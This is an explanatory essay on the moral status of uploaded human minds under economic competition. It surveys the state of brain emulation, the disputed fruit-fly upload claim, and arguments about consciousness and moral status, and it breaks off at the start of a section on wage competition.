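# Does the moral status of uploaded minds under competitive pressure differ from that of biological humans?

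## What is an uploaded mind, and what does it mean to ask about its moral status?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a computer emulation of a particular human brain. In the usual proposal, researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to rebuild its workings in software, and the running program would think and remember much as that person did. Nobody has built one, but the idea has interested philosophers and economists, partly because an upload could do things no human can, such as run as a thousand copies at once. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition among such copies would drive their pay down to the cost of keeping them running. Whether these uploads would count morally as much as humans do depends on what an upload is and what it means for a being to count morally.

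### The steps of emulation

The technical name for mind uploading is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three steps.

Researchers first record the activity of a living brain. They need to pick out single neurons and, ideally, single spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons use to signal to one another. Hospital scanners are far too coarse for this, so researchers insert electrodes into the tissue or use fluorescent markers that brighten when a cell is active. They use the recordings to help set the parameters of the brain model, and later to check whether the model behaves as the brain did.

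The next step is to map the brain's structure, which requires the brain to be dead. Technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image them, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a wiring diagram that shows which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions between them). Anyone uploaded by this method would lose the original brain.

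In the last step, researchers turn each neuron into a set of equations and run the whole network on a computer. A common simple model is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs, lets the total drain away over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models include the channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. Researchers tune the model until it reproduces the recorded activity, then test it on recordings they did not use for tuning. They can also connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the original's.

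An emulation differs from a simulation, although people often use the words interchangeably. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them, while an emulation matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

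A human's claim to moral consideration presumably rests on what goes on inside the head, and speech and movement are only signs of it. A program trained on a dead man's letters might produce the sentence "I am afraid of being switched off", but this would be evidence about the letters rather than about any fear in the program. If a faithful emulation produced the same sentence, it would do so through the processes that produce such sentences in a frightened person.

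The phrase "at some chosen level" leaves the definition incomplete, because nobody knows which details a faithful emulation needs. Everyone includes neurons and synapses, but hormones, glial cells (the non-neuronal cells of the brain) and even individual molecules might also be necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. They propose a minimum standard that includes an accurate connectome, diverse cell types and connections that grow and die back with experience. A model could meet that standard and still be a poor likeness of its original. An upload in the sense that matters here would also need to closely resemble the person it came from, including their memories and temperament.

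### Where the technology stands

Recording brain activity is far behind. No one has recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the nearest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a roundworm with only 302 of them. Most such recordings are too slow to separate individual spikes. The largest recording in mice covers about one million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain.

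Mapping has advanced faster. The estimated cost per reconstructed neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome, published in 1986, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Complete connectomes now exist for the worm and the fruit fly. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The comparable human map covers a single cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in which Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons. Mapping all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion. That estimate is probably too low, because mammalian neurons are large and intricate and take more checking than those of a fish larva.

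Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that the model was not a copy of anyone's brain, because the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick concludes that how faithful a model can be depends on how completely scientists can measure the brain in question, and a bigger computer does not supply the missing measurements.

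Projects to build a "digital twin" of the brain can sound closer to uploading than they are. Stanford University started one in November 2026 that will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). This imaging does not resolve single neurons, so the result will be a simulation under the definitions above.

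Forecasts for brain emulation vary. The start-up Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The McGovern Institute at MIT cites an estimate of 10 to 15 years for mapping the mouse brain, which is only one of the three steps. Asimov Press estimates that, given recent advances, the mapping would take about five years and $100 million. It considers a human brain on a computer plausible within a few decades, but not within a few years.

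### The fruit-fly claim

In March 2026 Eon appeared to have uploaded an insect earlier than expected. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced it in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), which gave the fly "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what the figure measured. A video that drew millions of views showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating, beside a display of flickering neurons.

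Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the fly works. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in a fly brain model made of about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body in a real fly, and converts their activity into simple instructions such as "go forward" or "turn". A ready-made virtual body carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

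Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model already contained routines for walking and grooming, which the brain model merely triggered. Almost any signal, even a random one, could then produce behavior that looks like a fly's. The foundation promotes brain emulation, so hostility to the goal does not explain its verdict. It adds that the flickering neurons belonged to a separate model of the visual system, which does not represent any individual fly. The foundation wanted evidence that the roughly 100,000 neurons fired in the patterns and rhythms of a living fly's, and Eon had offered none.

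Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point by experiment. Her team connected a simulation of the *worm's* connectome to a virtual fly body and got the hybrid to walk using deep reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error. The hybrid does not replicate Eon's set-up exactly, since Eon describes setting some of its links between brain and body by hand, but it shows that a virtual fly's walking is very weak evidence that a fly's brain is producing the movement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who doubt that Eon's model is any more accurate than a random network would be.

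Eon had conceded much of this. In its technical account, it calls the visual activity "decorative" and says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Andregg noted that the fly could not form long-term memories. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

Similar claims are likely to recur. After the new male fly map came out in September, hobbyists connected it to video games, and some onlookers worried that they were torturing a fly. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He points out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The brain model that Eon used fills this gap crudely.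 It gives every neuron the same settings and calculates the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by one constant for the whole brain, with a positive sign if the connection excites and a negative sign if it inhibits.

Andregg took a different view, writing that nobody knows what the fly experiences and that the company would try to give it a rich environment just in case. His caution may be premature for this fly, but the same worry would be hard to dismiss if someone ran a faithful copy of a human brain. No such copy exists, so any claim about how uploads would live, or what anyone would owe them, is conditional on someone building one.

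### Status, welfare and what others owe

A being has moral status if others must take its interests into account for its own sake. An interest is something that can go better or worse for the being itself, such as avoiding pain or continuing to live. Kicking a dog may wrong its owner, but most people think the dog gives us a reason not to kick it even if it has no owner. Smashing a parked car wrongs the owner rather than the car, because a car has no interests. It needs oil to run, but a seized engine isn't worse for the car itself.

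Sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is the least disputed ground for having interests. A being that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. Whether an upload would be sentient is an open question, and the engineering literature is little help. Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly set consciousness and ethics aside. Many people believe that moral status comes in degrees, and that a mouse has some, but less than a human. If they are right, showing that an upload has *some* status would not settle whether its interests count as much as a human's.

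A being's moral status is separate from how well its life goes. A man held in forced labour at a brick kiln has the same moral status as a free man who lives down the road, although his life is much worse. Others owe the captive things that they do not owe his neighbour, starting with his release and his unpaid wages. His misery does not make his interests count for less, and his treatment is a grave wrong precisely because they count in full.

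People can also owe different things to two beings whose moral status and welfare are equal. A mother owes her own child meals and attention that she does not owe an equally happy child across the street, though neither child matters more than the other. Similarly, a person who had herself copied might have duties to the uploaded copies that a stranger would not.

Arguments about uploads go wrong when they confuse moral status, welfare and what others owe an upload. If an upload works all day and earns only enough to keep running, that is evidence about its welfare, and perhaps about what its employer owes it, but not about its moral status. Proof that it has the same status as a human wouldn't show that its life is bad either, since many people with full moral status work hard and are glad to be alive.

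### Hanson's scenario and the life of an upload

Hanson calls uploads "ems". In his scenario, scanning works and hardware is cheap. Once someone has scanned a good engineer, another copy of her costs little more than the computer to run her on, so people keep adding copies as long as an extra one earns more than it costs. The growing supply of labour pushes wages down to subsistence level, which for an upload means just enough to cover hardware, power and upkeep. Uploads that cannot earn that much get switched off. Each step rests on debatable assumptions about markets and law, but the outcome is specific enough to examine.

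Much of what is strange in the scenario follows from the fact that a computer can store an upload's complete state at any moment. A copy is a second running upload that starts from the same stored state as the first and then has its own experiences. The two share every memory at the instant of copying, but an hour later one might have argued with a client while the other read a contract, and they have begun to diverge. Hanson uses "spur" for a copy made for one short task and then ended.

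An upload's speed is also adjustable. Its subjective time, meaning the time it experiences, runs faster or slower than clock time depending on the hardware. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through about two years and nine months in a single day. An upload could also run slower than a human. The Fudan model ran at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. Andregg expects uploads to run faster than humans and points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, but that ratio overstates the likely gain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that memory and the links between processors are now the main bottlenecks for brains of mammalian size.

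Pausing means stopping an upload while keeping its state, so that someone could run it again. From the inside, a pause might be like dreamless sleep, except that no living body carries on in the meantime and the pause could last a week or a century. Deletion means ending an upload without keeping a record of its latest state, though an older record may survive. If an operator saves an upload at nine in the morning, runs it until five and then ends it without saving again, a new copy could start from the nine o'clock state, but it would remember nothing of the hours that followed. This still counts as deletion, and it has no close counterpart in human life, where death normally leaves nothing to restart.

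### The question in its exact form

Asking whether the moral status of uploads under competition differs from that of biological humans involves two comparisons. Suppose a company scans Ana, an accountant, and starts two uploads from the scan. One lives on a trust fund and spends its days as it likes. The other does accounts for a subsistence wage and faces deletion if it falls behind. Comparing Ana with the first upload tests whether running on a computer affects a mind's moral status, and comparing the two uploads tests whether competition does.

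Competition is a circumstance, like poverty or captivity. If the two uploads have the same kind of mind, a difference in wealth seems no better a reason to weigh their interests differently than it would be for two humans. Competition could still change moral status indirectly. Employers might keep selecting or editing uploads until the remaining workers had lost something on which status depends, such as the ability to suffer. Competition might also alter what counts as one individual. If Ana's upload works through a thousand spurs that last an hour each, it is not obvious whether there are a thousand beings with interests to weigh or one being spread across a thousand machines.

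Some philosophers would dispute the premise because they think that status depends partly on a being's relationships and its place in a community. On this view, a friendless, disposable upload could have a lower status than a cherished one with the same mind. The view also threatens the status of a hermit or an abandoned child, so its defenders usually add some further basis for status. If that basis lies in the mind, the worker has it just as the upload on the trust fund does. All of this assumes that the upload on the trust fund has the same status as Ana. If no upload ever had that status, competition could not be the reason the worker lacks it.

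## Would an emulated human brain have interests that count?

Ana's upload on the trust fund has money and free time, so if its interests count for less than hers, the reason must be the kind of being it is. Philosophers disagree about what gives a being moral status, but most of their theories would give a faithful upload the same status as its original if it were conscious. They disagree most about whether it would be conscious.

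### What moral status might rest on

Few people now deny that ordinary adult humans have moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, many philosophers credit them with "full moral status", the highest degree there is. This status gives others an extremely strong reason not to kill them or experiment on them, even to save several other people. Some philosophers think it also gives others strong reasons to help them and treat them fairly. Beings with full status have it equally. Jeff McMahan writes that, on the usual view, how wrong it is to kill such a being does not depend on factors such as its age, intelligence, temperament or social circumstances. If that is right, an upload with full status would keep it however poor it became.

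If moral status depends on sentience, Ana's upload has interests only if it can feel. If it can, utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's welfare, would weigh its pain by intensity and duration, just as they weigh Ana's. Duration presumably means subjective time, so a fast upload could experience an hour of suffering in a few seconds of clock time.

Some philosophers reserve full status for beings with more sophisticated abilities, such as reasoning and planning a life. A faithful upload of an adult would pass this test more easily than a newborn. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that sentience and intelligence both come in degrees, so a theory must explain how much of either is enough. Ana and her upload would fall on the same side of any such threshold, unless real reasoning requires a consciousness that the upload lacks. Other philosophers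 think it is enough to have preferences and act on them. On their view, an upload that pursued Ana's goals but felt nothing might still have interests that count.

Membership of the human species is a less promising basis for an upload's moral status, because an upload would have human memories but no human cells. Basing status on species is appealing because it matches what most people believe, that newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments have full status while most animals do not. But it is hard to see why biological classification should matter in itself, since it would also exclude an alien who thought and suffered as we do.

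The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status, and that relationships with others can raise the status of a being with lesser capacities, such as a pet or a baby. Another philosopher, Shelly Kagan, thinks that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar abilities because the human could easily have turned out otherwise. His reasoning might also protect an upload badly damaged by a faulty scan.

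### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an operation that uploads a patient while she is awake. In the version retold in *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011), devices monitor a thin layer of neurons at the surface of her brain until a computer can mimic them and take over their work. If she says she feels no change, the surgeons remove that layer and go on to the next, until no brain is left. Her report is little evidence that she still feels anything, because a computer that does everything the neurons did will make her say she feels fine either way.

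The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used a similar operation in a more careful argument for functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts work together and not on what they are made of. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules for how those states depend on earlier states and inputs and how they produce outputs. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share this organization in enough detail to fix everything they are disposed to do. Chalmers argues that isomorphs have the same conscious experiences, whatever their material.

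Suppose Chalmers is wrong, and a silicon robot with the same organization as his brain feels nothing. He is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms. Engineers replace one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job, converting chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back. They replace more neurons, one at a time, until he consists entirely of chips and is in effect the robot. Every version of him in the series behaves the same way, although the first has rich experiences and the last has none.

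If the robot at the end of the series is not conscious, experience must disappear somewhere as chips replace the neurons. If it disappeared all at once, swapping a single neuron for a chip and back would turn experience off and on. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the known laws of nature contain no such sudden breaks. Otherwise experience would fade gradually, a case he calls "fading qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience. A man halfway through the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red and feel a slight twinge where Chalmers has a headache. Joe would still exclaim about bright uniforms, because his organization has not changed, and if beliefs depend on organization, he would also believe what he says. He would be awake, attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers considers such a person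 so unlikely that he rejects the initial assumption and concludes that the robot is conscious.

In the philosopher John Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises he is going blind as the chips go in. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the patient's head for this horror to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle does not think the chips are having the new thoughts. Another objection is that some blind people sincerely insist they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

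The fading qualia argument leaves open whether the robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, he describes "dancing qualia". If the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series of replacements, then replacing some tenth of the brain must make a difference large enough to notice. Engineers build that tenth in silicon, install it beside the original tissue and connect a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would change Chalmers's experience of the apple on his desk from red to blue or back, but he would notice nothing, since his functional organization stays the same. If this were possible, he adds, our experiences might be dancing all the time as the molecules in our neurons change, without our knowing.

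This matters for uploads because a conscious upload that felt pleasure where its original felt pain would have very different interests. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument does not settle whether a fast upload would feel as its original did, because engineers cannot swap a circuit that runs at a very different speed into a brain. But he thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to alter an experience.

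Another difference could matter more: the robot has a chip for every neuron, while an upload would be a program sharing its processors among billions of modelled neurons. Chalmers extends the argument by replacing the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another. These people gradually take over each other's jobs and keep written records, until one person does all the work using marks on paper. He argues that if the organization survives each change, the experience does too, although it would not belong to the person doing the writing. Many people who accept that the robot is conscious will hesitate at this point, but an upload on an ordinary computer could be conscious only if something like this step is right.

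### Which premises critics reject

The fading argument depends on the premise that a rational being whose mind is working properly cannot be badly wrong about its own experience. *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2024) reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers says that Joe has no malfunction because his functional organization is normal. But someone who doubts that functional organization determines what we feel has no reason to accept it as the test of a healthy mind.

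Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the switch case. If the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals as before, he argues, introspection could easily miss a real change in experience. Chalmers's argument also risks circularity. People who think the robot feels nothing ignore its claim to see red, so they need a reason to trust the same claim from Joe, whose brain is half robot. Chalmers could answer that our own neurons change so much that distrusting Joe means distrusting ourselves, but this only makes the critics' position uncomfortable and doesn't show that it is false.

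Mogensen tries to avoid a case like Joe's. In his version of the series, the patient definitely has the rich experience of the game at the start and definitely has no experience at the end. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether he has the rich experience, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, but he definitely has no paler experience in its place. So no single chip turns the experience off, and the patient is never definitely conscious yet wrong about what he feels.

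This would make sense if an experience is just a certain pattern of activity across a living brain. As chips replace cells, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes gradually less clear that it counts as brain activity. A complete upload would be the last case in the series, where the patient feels nothing.

Mogensen's answer requires beings that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious, which many philosophers, including both Chalmers and Searle, think cannot exist. He also regards his reliance on whole-brain patterns as the weakest part of his case. He claims only to have exposed weaknesses in Chalmers's argument, and recommends being less confident that something made of very different materials could be conscious. That seems reasonable, because although the replacement argument shows that denying consciousness to an isomorph has strange consequences, consciousness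 is strange enough that some of them might be true.

### Simulation, integrated information and life

Some critics respond to the replacement story with a separate argument that a computer is the wrong kind of thing to be conscious, rather than looking for a flaw in it. Searle pointed out in 1980 that water pipes or wind machines could have the same organization as a brain, and argued that they would not be conscious. Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons do produce experience, even though that seems equally strange.

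Critics of computer consciousness often argue that a computer can model a hurricane without anyone getting wet, so perhaps it can model a brain in pain without anyone being hurt. In *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor answers that a simulated calculator really does add. This example shows that some activities survive being simulated, but not that pain is one of them. A simulated brain could produce pain if pain is a kind of computation, but not if pain is a physical product of the brain, as rain is of a hurricane.

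Functionalists can add that an emulation, unlike a mere simulation, reproduces the brain's internal causal processes. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that no ordinary computer could do this in the way consciousness requires.

Integrated information theory starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as unity, and derives from them what a conscious physical system must be like. It gives each system a score, Φ (phi), which depends on how richly the system's physical parts affect one another as a single whole. In an upload, one modelled neuron may appear to excite another, but the computer produces this effect by passing numbers through the same few circuits that handle everything else. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that Φ therefore stays low even if one looks at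 the program rather than the hardware, because components such as the processor still cause the effects. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that the computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

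*What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. On this view, an upload might be conscious on a machine with a physical circuit for every neuron. If its owner moved it to an ordinary data centre, it would lose nearly all its experience, even though it would still report headaches.

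Bostrom and Shulman (2023), who defend the view that uploads can be conscious in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, reject integrated information theory for roughly this reason. They think an account of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. The upload in the data centre would complain of a headache because of the same sequence of modelled neural events as before. If the feeling makes no difference to the upload's complaint, it is hard to see what difference it makes to a human's. Supporters of the theory can reply that they begin with experience itself, and that systems that do the same things can still differ in what they are. They would give the upload's complaints little weight as evidence. The reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on the theory's starting assumptions.

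The neuroscientist Anil Seth has a different objection to functionalism. He argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Engineers keep a computer's software separate from its hardware, but in a brain it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate what a cell computes from what it does to stay alive. Seth cites work by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire to clear the waste products of their metabolism. A perfect silicon replacement for such a neuron would need its own metabolism, so Seth concludes that Chalmers's operation fails at the first neuron.

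Chalmers had already considered the possibility that silicon cannot do a neuron's job. If it can't, he says, then no silicon isomorph exists and his principle remains true of whatever isomorphs there are. But the principle would then imply nothing about uploads. A better functionalist reply is that an upload's builders could include the metabolism in the model. The program would only need to calculate how waste affects the cell's firing, not clear any real waste. Carboncopies, the foundation that criticised the fruit-fly claim, acknowledges that brain emulation assumes such a calculation can stop at some suitable level of detail. Seth could still object that a modelled metabolism keeps nothing alive, and the question would again be whether simulating a brain is like simulating a storm or a calculator.

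Seth also thinks that time affects brains and computers differently. An algorithm remains the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, while a living cell has to resist decay at every moment. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, hold that a computation run in half the time produces the same experience. On their view, an operator could pause Ana's upload mid-thought and resume it a century later without disturbing the thought.

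Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers could perhaps build them into a machine. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth himself considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible as systems become more like brains or living things. An upload would be far more like a brain than today's AI is, though no more alive. Seth's argument is therefore a serious reason to doubt that uploads would be conscious, but it does not show that they would be unconscious.

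### Same mind, different material

Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have proposed a principle of substrate non-discrimination. As Bostrom and Shulman set it out, two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. A companion principle extends this to beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Under these principles, if a faithful upload of Ana had the same experiences as she does, it would have the same moral status, even though it is made of different material and came from a scan.

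The case for both principles is that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from this premise and adds that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. A person with a metal hip matters as much as she did before the operation, and it is hard to see why a silicon neuron would change that if it left her thoughts and feelings the same. Whether the upload is the same person as Ana doesn't matter here, since a new person would have interests too.

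The non-discrimination principle cannot show that an upload is conscious, because it applies only to beings that have the same experiences. Bostrom and Shulman assert separately that "sufficiently high-fidelity human brain emulations would be conscious". They refer readers to Chalmers for the supporting arguments and offer all their propositions "very tentatively". A supporter of integrated information theory could accept the moral principle in full and still give no weight to an upload on an ordinary computer. Bostrom and Shulman also note that theories like Warren's and Kagan's may create exceptions.

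The economist Bryan Caplan denies that uploads would be conscious. In a 2016 argument with Robin Hanson about whether people would enslave uploads, Caplan wrote that uploads would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. On this assumption, he considered their enslavement a great outcome because it would make humans rich and hurt nobody. In his Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, he complains that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind while quietly assuming that uploads are as human as we are. Caplan has a point, since an economic model of uploads would work the same way if none of them felt anything. But he does not argue for his own assumption in either piece.

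Dan Hill, one of Caplan's readers, asked how an upload could be a perfect substitute for a human mind yet lack consciousness, which seems to be a defining feature of a human mind. He also asked which component the upload's makers were supposed to leave out. Another reader, Jan Mikkelsen, noticed that Caplan expected employers to find out what uploads could do by threatening them with horrible pain. Caplan therefore seems to assume that uploads can suffer.

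Caplan could reply that the makers leave nothing out, and that the upload still feels no fear even though the program copies the brain's fear circuits and these make it work harder. Such an upload would be a perfect substitute for the employer, who is paying for the work, but a poor one for a dying man who had paid for a scan in the hope of enjoying more life. Hill's objection therefore doesn't prove that a working upload must be conscious, but it gives Caplan reason to explain where Chalmers's argument goes wrong. In the comments on Caplan's review, Hanson added that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be cut out of a brain while the rest kept working. Whether competition could eventually remove consciousness is a separate question, since the result would no longer be a faithful upload.

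Caplan's view also has an awkward consequence for an upload of Caplan. The upload would remember being certain that uploads feel nothing. It would then look at an apple, seem to itself to see red, and presumably decide that it had been wrong. The human Caplan would have to say that the upload's new opinion was false, even though it had reasoned exactly as he would have in its place.

### Goals without feeling

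Even if Caplan is right and Ana's upload feels nothing, it would still act on her goals. It might save money for her daughter's education and turn down work it judged dishonest. If someone emptied its bank account, it would protest and try to get the money back. Some philosophers would say a being like this has interests, because things can go better or worse by its own standards.

The best reason to agree with them is that people seem to be harmed by things they never feel. If a woman's husband deceives her for forty years and she never finds out, many people think her life went worse than she believed, because she wanted a faithful husband and didn't have one. If an unfulfilled wish can be bad for her regardless of how it feels, perhaps it can also be bad for a being that has no feelings.

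But the woman does have feelings, and her wish for a faithful husband is connected to what she loves and fears. It is less clear that a system with no capacity for feeling wants things in a sense that matters. A thermostat acts to keep a room at a set temperature, but opening a window doesn't wrong it. Unlike a thermostat, the unfeeling upload can weigh reasons, make plans and change its mind. Those abilities may be enough for respect on a theory that values autonomy, but they would count for nothing on a theory that values only welfare if nothing could feel good or bad to the upload.

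Bostrom and Shulman also mention that contractarians, who base morality on rules it would be reasonable to agree to, might give weight to a digital mind because it could greatly help or harm us. This could be a good reason to keep promises to an unfeeling upload, but it is not obviously a reason to do so for the upload's own sake, which moral status requires.

Even if the unfeeling upload did have moral status, it would have fewer interests than Ana. It could not feel pain or boredom, and constant work would not exhaust it. Its only interests would be in achieving its goals, perhaps including its own survival. Most of the harms people fear for uploads under competition would therefore not affect it.

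### Acting without an answer

Seth says that many leading experts in AI and neuroscience regard machine consciousness as a question of when rather than if, though he disagrees. Their confidence concerns machines in general, and experts have no agreed test for consciousness. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg suggests that someone may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. A confused answer would be useful because it might reveal that the scan had failed. A fluent "yes" would tell us much less, because any accurate emulation would answer as its original would, so functionalists and their critics should both expect a "yes". Chalmers makes the same point about his switch. He could have the circuit installed and report what he saw, but everyone knows in advance that he would report no change.

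In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) responds to this uncertainty with a cautious rule for virtual animals, the principle of analogy. Under this principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it "correspondingly". If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, they should not pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. They could also give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. Sandberg told Live Science that people should be equally cautious with human uploads and assume that they have feelings and rights, even while doubting it.

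Caution has drawbacks if the assumption is false. Sandberg himself points out that early scans might produce many damaged emulations. If letting a human patient in the same condition die is wrong, then switching these emulations off would be wrong too, and they could use a great deal of computing power with no hope of a cure. Seth worries that people who give rights to machines may be unable to turn them off when the machines act against human interests. For human uploads, these drawbacks seem smaller than the harm of the opposite mistake, which would be to torture or kill people on the basis of a disputed theory.

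A less demanding policy is to weigh an upload's interests by the probability that it has any. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance that uploads feel pain could treat hurting a thousand of them as about as bad as hurting 250 humans. But 250 is an average of very different possibilities. If Chalmers is right, all thousand faithful uploads suffer, whereas if integrated information theory is right and they run on ordinary computers, hardly any suffering occurs. A society that relied on this average would risk being wrong about all its uploads at once, and the size of the possible error would grow with their number.

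The probability that an upload matters is also separate from how much it would matter if it did. A hunter who sees a shape in the bushes might think there is a one in four chance that it is a man. He should not shoot, because the shape may be a man with full moral status, not something with a quarter of it.

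## Would competition put uploads on subsistence wages and under threat of deletion?

If uploads have interests, their welfare will depend partly on what their work pays. Hanson predicts that uploads would earn little more than the cost of running them. This follows from ordinary economics if copying is cheap and unrestricted, and even Caplan, who rejects most of Hanson's scenario, agrees. The two economists disagree about whether uploads would work as free people or as slaves.

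### How copying lowers the wage

An employer will pay a worker no more than the business gains from having one more worker. That gain shrinks as employers add workers without adding physical capital, such as machines and buildings. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, AI that could do any human job. If such workers multiplied much faster than physical capital, the shortage of capital would hold back production and wages would crash. Human populations grow slowly because children take about twenty years to raise and train, but a copy of an upload could start work at once with all the original's skills.

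Suppose the employers in some trade spend $40 million an hour on wages, however many workers they hire. With 1 million workers, each earns $40 an hour. Suppose also that anyone can run another copy of a trained upload for $10 an hour in hardware, power and upkeep. The first extra copies earn almost $40, which leaves nearly $30 for whoever pays the running costs, so people make more. As they do, the wage falls. At 4 million workers it reaches $10, and copying stops because the next copy would lose money. If the running cost then falls to $1, copying resumes until 40 million uploads earn $1 an hour each.

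In general, if employers spend B dollars an hour on wages and an upload costs c dollars an hour to run, the number of uploads settles at B/c and the wage at c. This assumes a fixed wage bill. A growing economy would spend more on labour, but in the end that would change only the number of uploads. If employers spent $400 million an hour and each upload cost $10 an hour to run, there would be 40 million uploads, still earning $10 an hour.

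Hanson's own formula has two more terms. He explained in io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* that the wage must also cover each copy's share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. The training share would usually be tiny. If training one excellent lawyer costs $1 million and a million copies split the cost, each owes a dollar. The extra amount is small if at least two suitable uploads will work for little.

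Skill would not protect an upload either. In a passage from his book that Econlib quotes, Hanson argues that copying would remove most of the extra pay that cleverer or healthier workers get today. Good lawyers earn more than janitors partly because there are few of them, but once someone has uploaded one good lawyer, employers can have as many copies as they want. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

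### Why a slightly slower worker cannot stay

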